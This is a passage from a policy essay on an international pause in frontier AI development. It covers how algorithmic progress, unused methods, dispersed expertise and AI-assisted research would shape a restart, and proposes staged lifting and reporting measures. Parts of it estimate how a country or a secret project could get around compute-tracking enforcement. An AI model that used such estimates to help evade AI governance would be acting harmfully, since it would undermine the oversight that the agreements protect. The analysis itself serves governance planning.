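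The two contributions are hard to separate because some methods work better in larger runs. In an example Davidson invented, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 methods in a run of the 2025 size, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result. The new methods would then be 2.5 times as efficient at that size, and the rest of the apparent gain would depend on the larger run. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much.

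If methods matter this much, new chips alone would improve models less. Somebody would still need to know the methods, and the best ones are in the private code of a few companies and the knowledge of their staff. The survival of expertise therefore matters more than it would if anyone could get a better model by buying more chips.

Unused methods could also build up during a pause. Under the deal that Forethought criticises, companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately use years of other people's discoveries. It might still struggle at first, since published methods leave out details, but it would know in advance that many of them worked. Unused methods would not build up in this way if progress had plateaued because good ideas were scarce.

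Better methods would also make a pause harder to enforce, because training would need fewer chips. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called McCandlish's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. One commenter replied that secret projects would be easier than the deal's designers had thought, so the pause could not last as long. Another commenter was less worried. He guessed that the newest methods had made training about three times as efficient, and pointed out that a secret project would still need a large run if dangerous abilities appeared only in the biggest models.

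### Planning for a restart

Calls for a slowdown now come from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Others have proposed much longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could last for decades.

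The dispersal of experts is not a reliable way to prevent a sudden restart. With 40 experts and no help from AI, the calculation gives a delay of several years, but most of the progress comes at the end of it. With help from stored AI systems, the delay nearly disappears. Lifting the limits in steps would be safer, because each step would release only part of the idle hardware and would show how quickly companies could use it.

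Keeping chips and people busy on permitted work would also reduce the jump. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable. Under a pacing agreement this falls to 20%, while 51% serves customers. If the agreement collapsed, the company could return to 66% almost at once, with staff who had never stopped running large systems. That change alone would give this research only 3.3 times as much computing power, far less than the hundreds or thousands of times in the most worrying forecasts. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. Any chips the company had bought in the meantime would add to the increase.

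The public would need a way to judge how ready companies were to restart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. If companies kept reporting those figures during a pause, outsiders could estimate how much research labour would be available when it ended. They would also need to know how many people still had recent experience of large training runs, which neither figure shows.

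People who want a pause to last can't rely on expertise fading. A ban that ran for decades might eventually become hard to break because nobody remembered how to run a large training job, the kind of loss MacKenzie and Spinardi expected in nuclear weapons design. But many of the same skills are needed to study dangerous systems and recognise a secret project, so a government that let them fade would weaken its own inspectors. It would also have to secure the stored weights and private code, since 40 experts with the equivalent of 1,000 more could finish a secret project in about 16 months.

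The number of experts still available when a pause ended would depend partly on whether companies knew the end date in advance. After the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* warned that companies would struggle to plan hiring and research if nobody knew whether the halt would be extended. Some would let their teams go, which would slow the restart. If governments announced a firm end date years ahead, companies could rehire, train newcomers on smaller training runs and order chips before then. Most of the time needed to rebuild lost expertise would then fall during the pause instead of after it.
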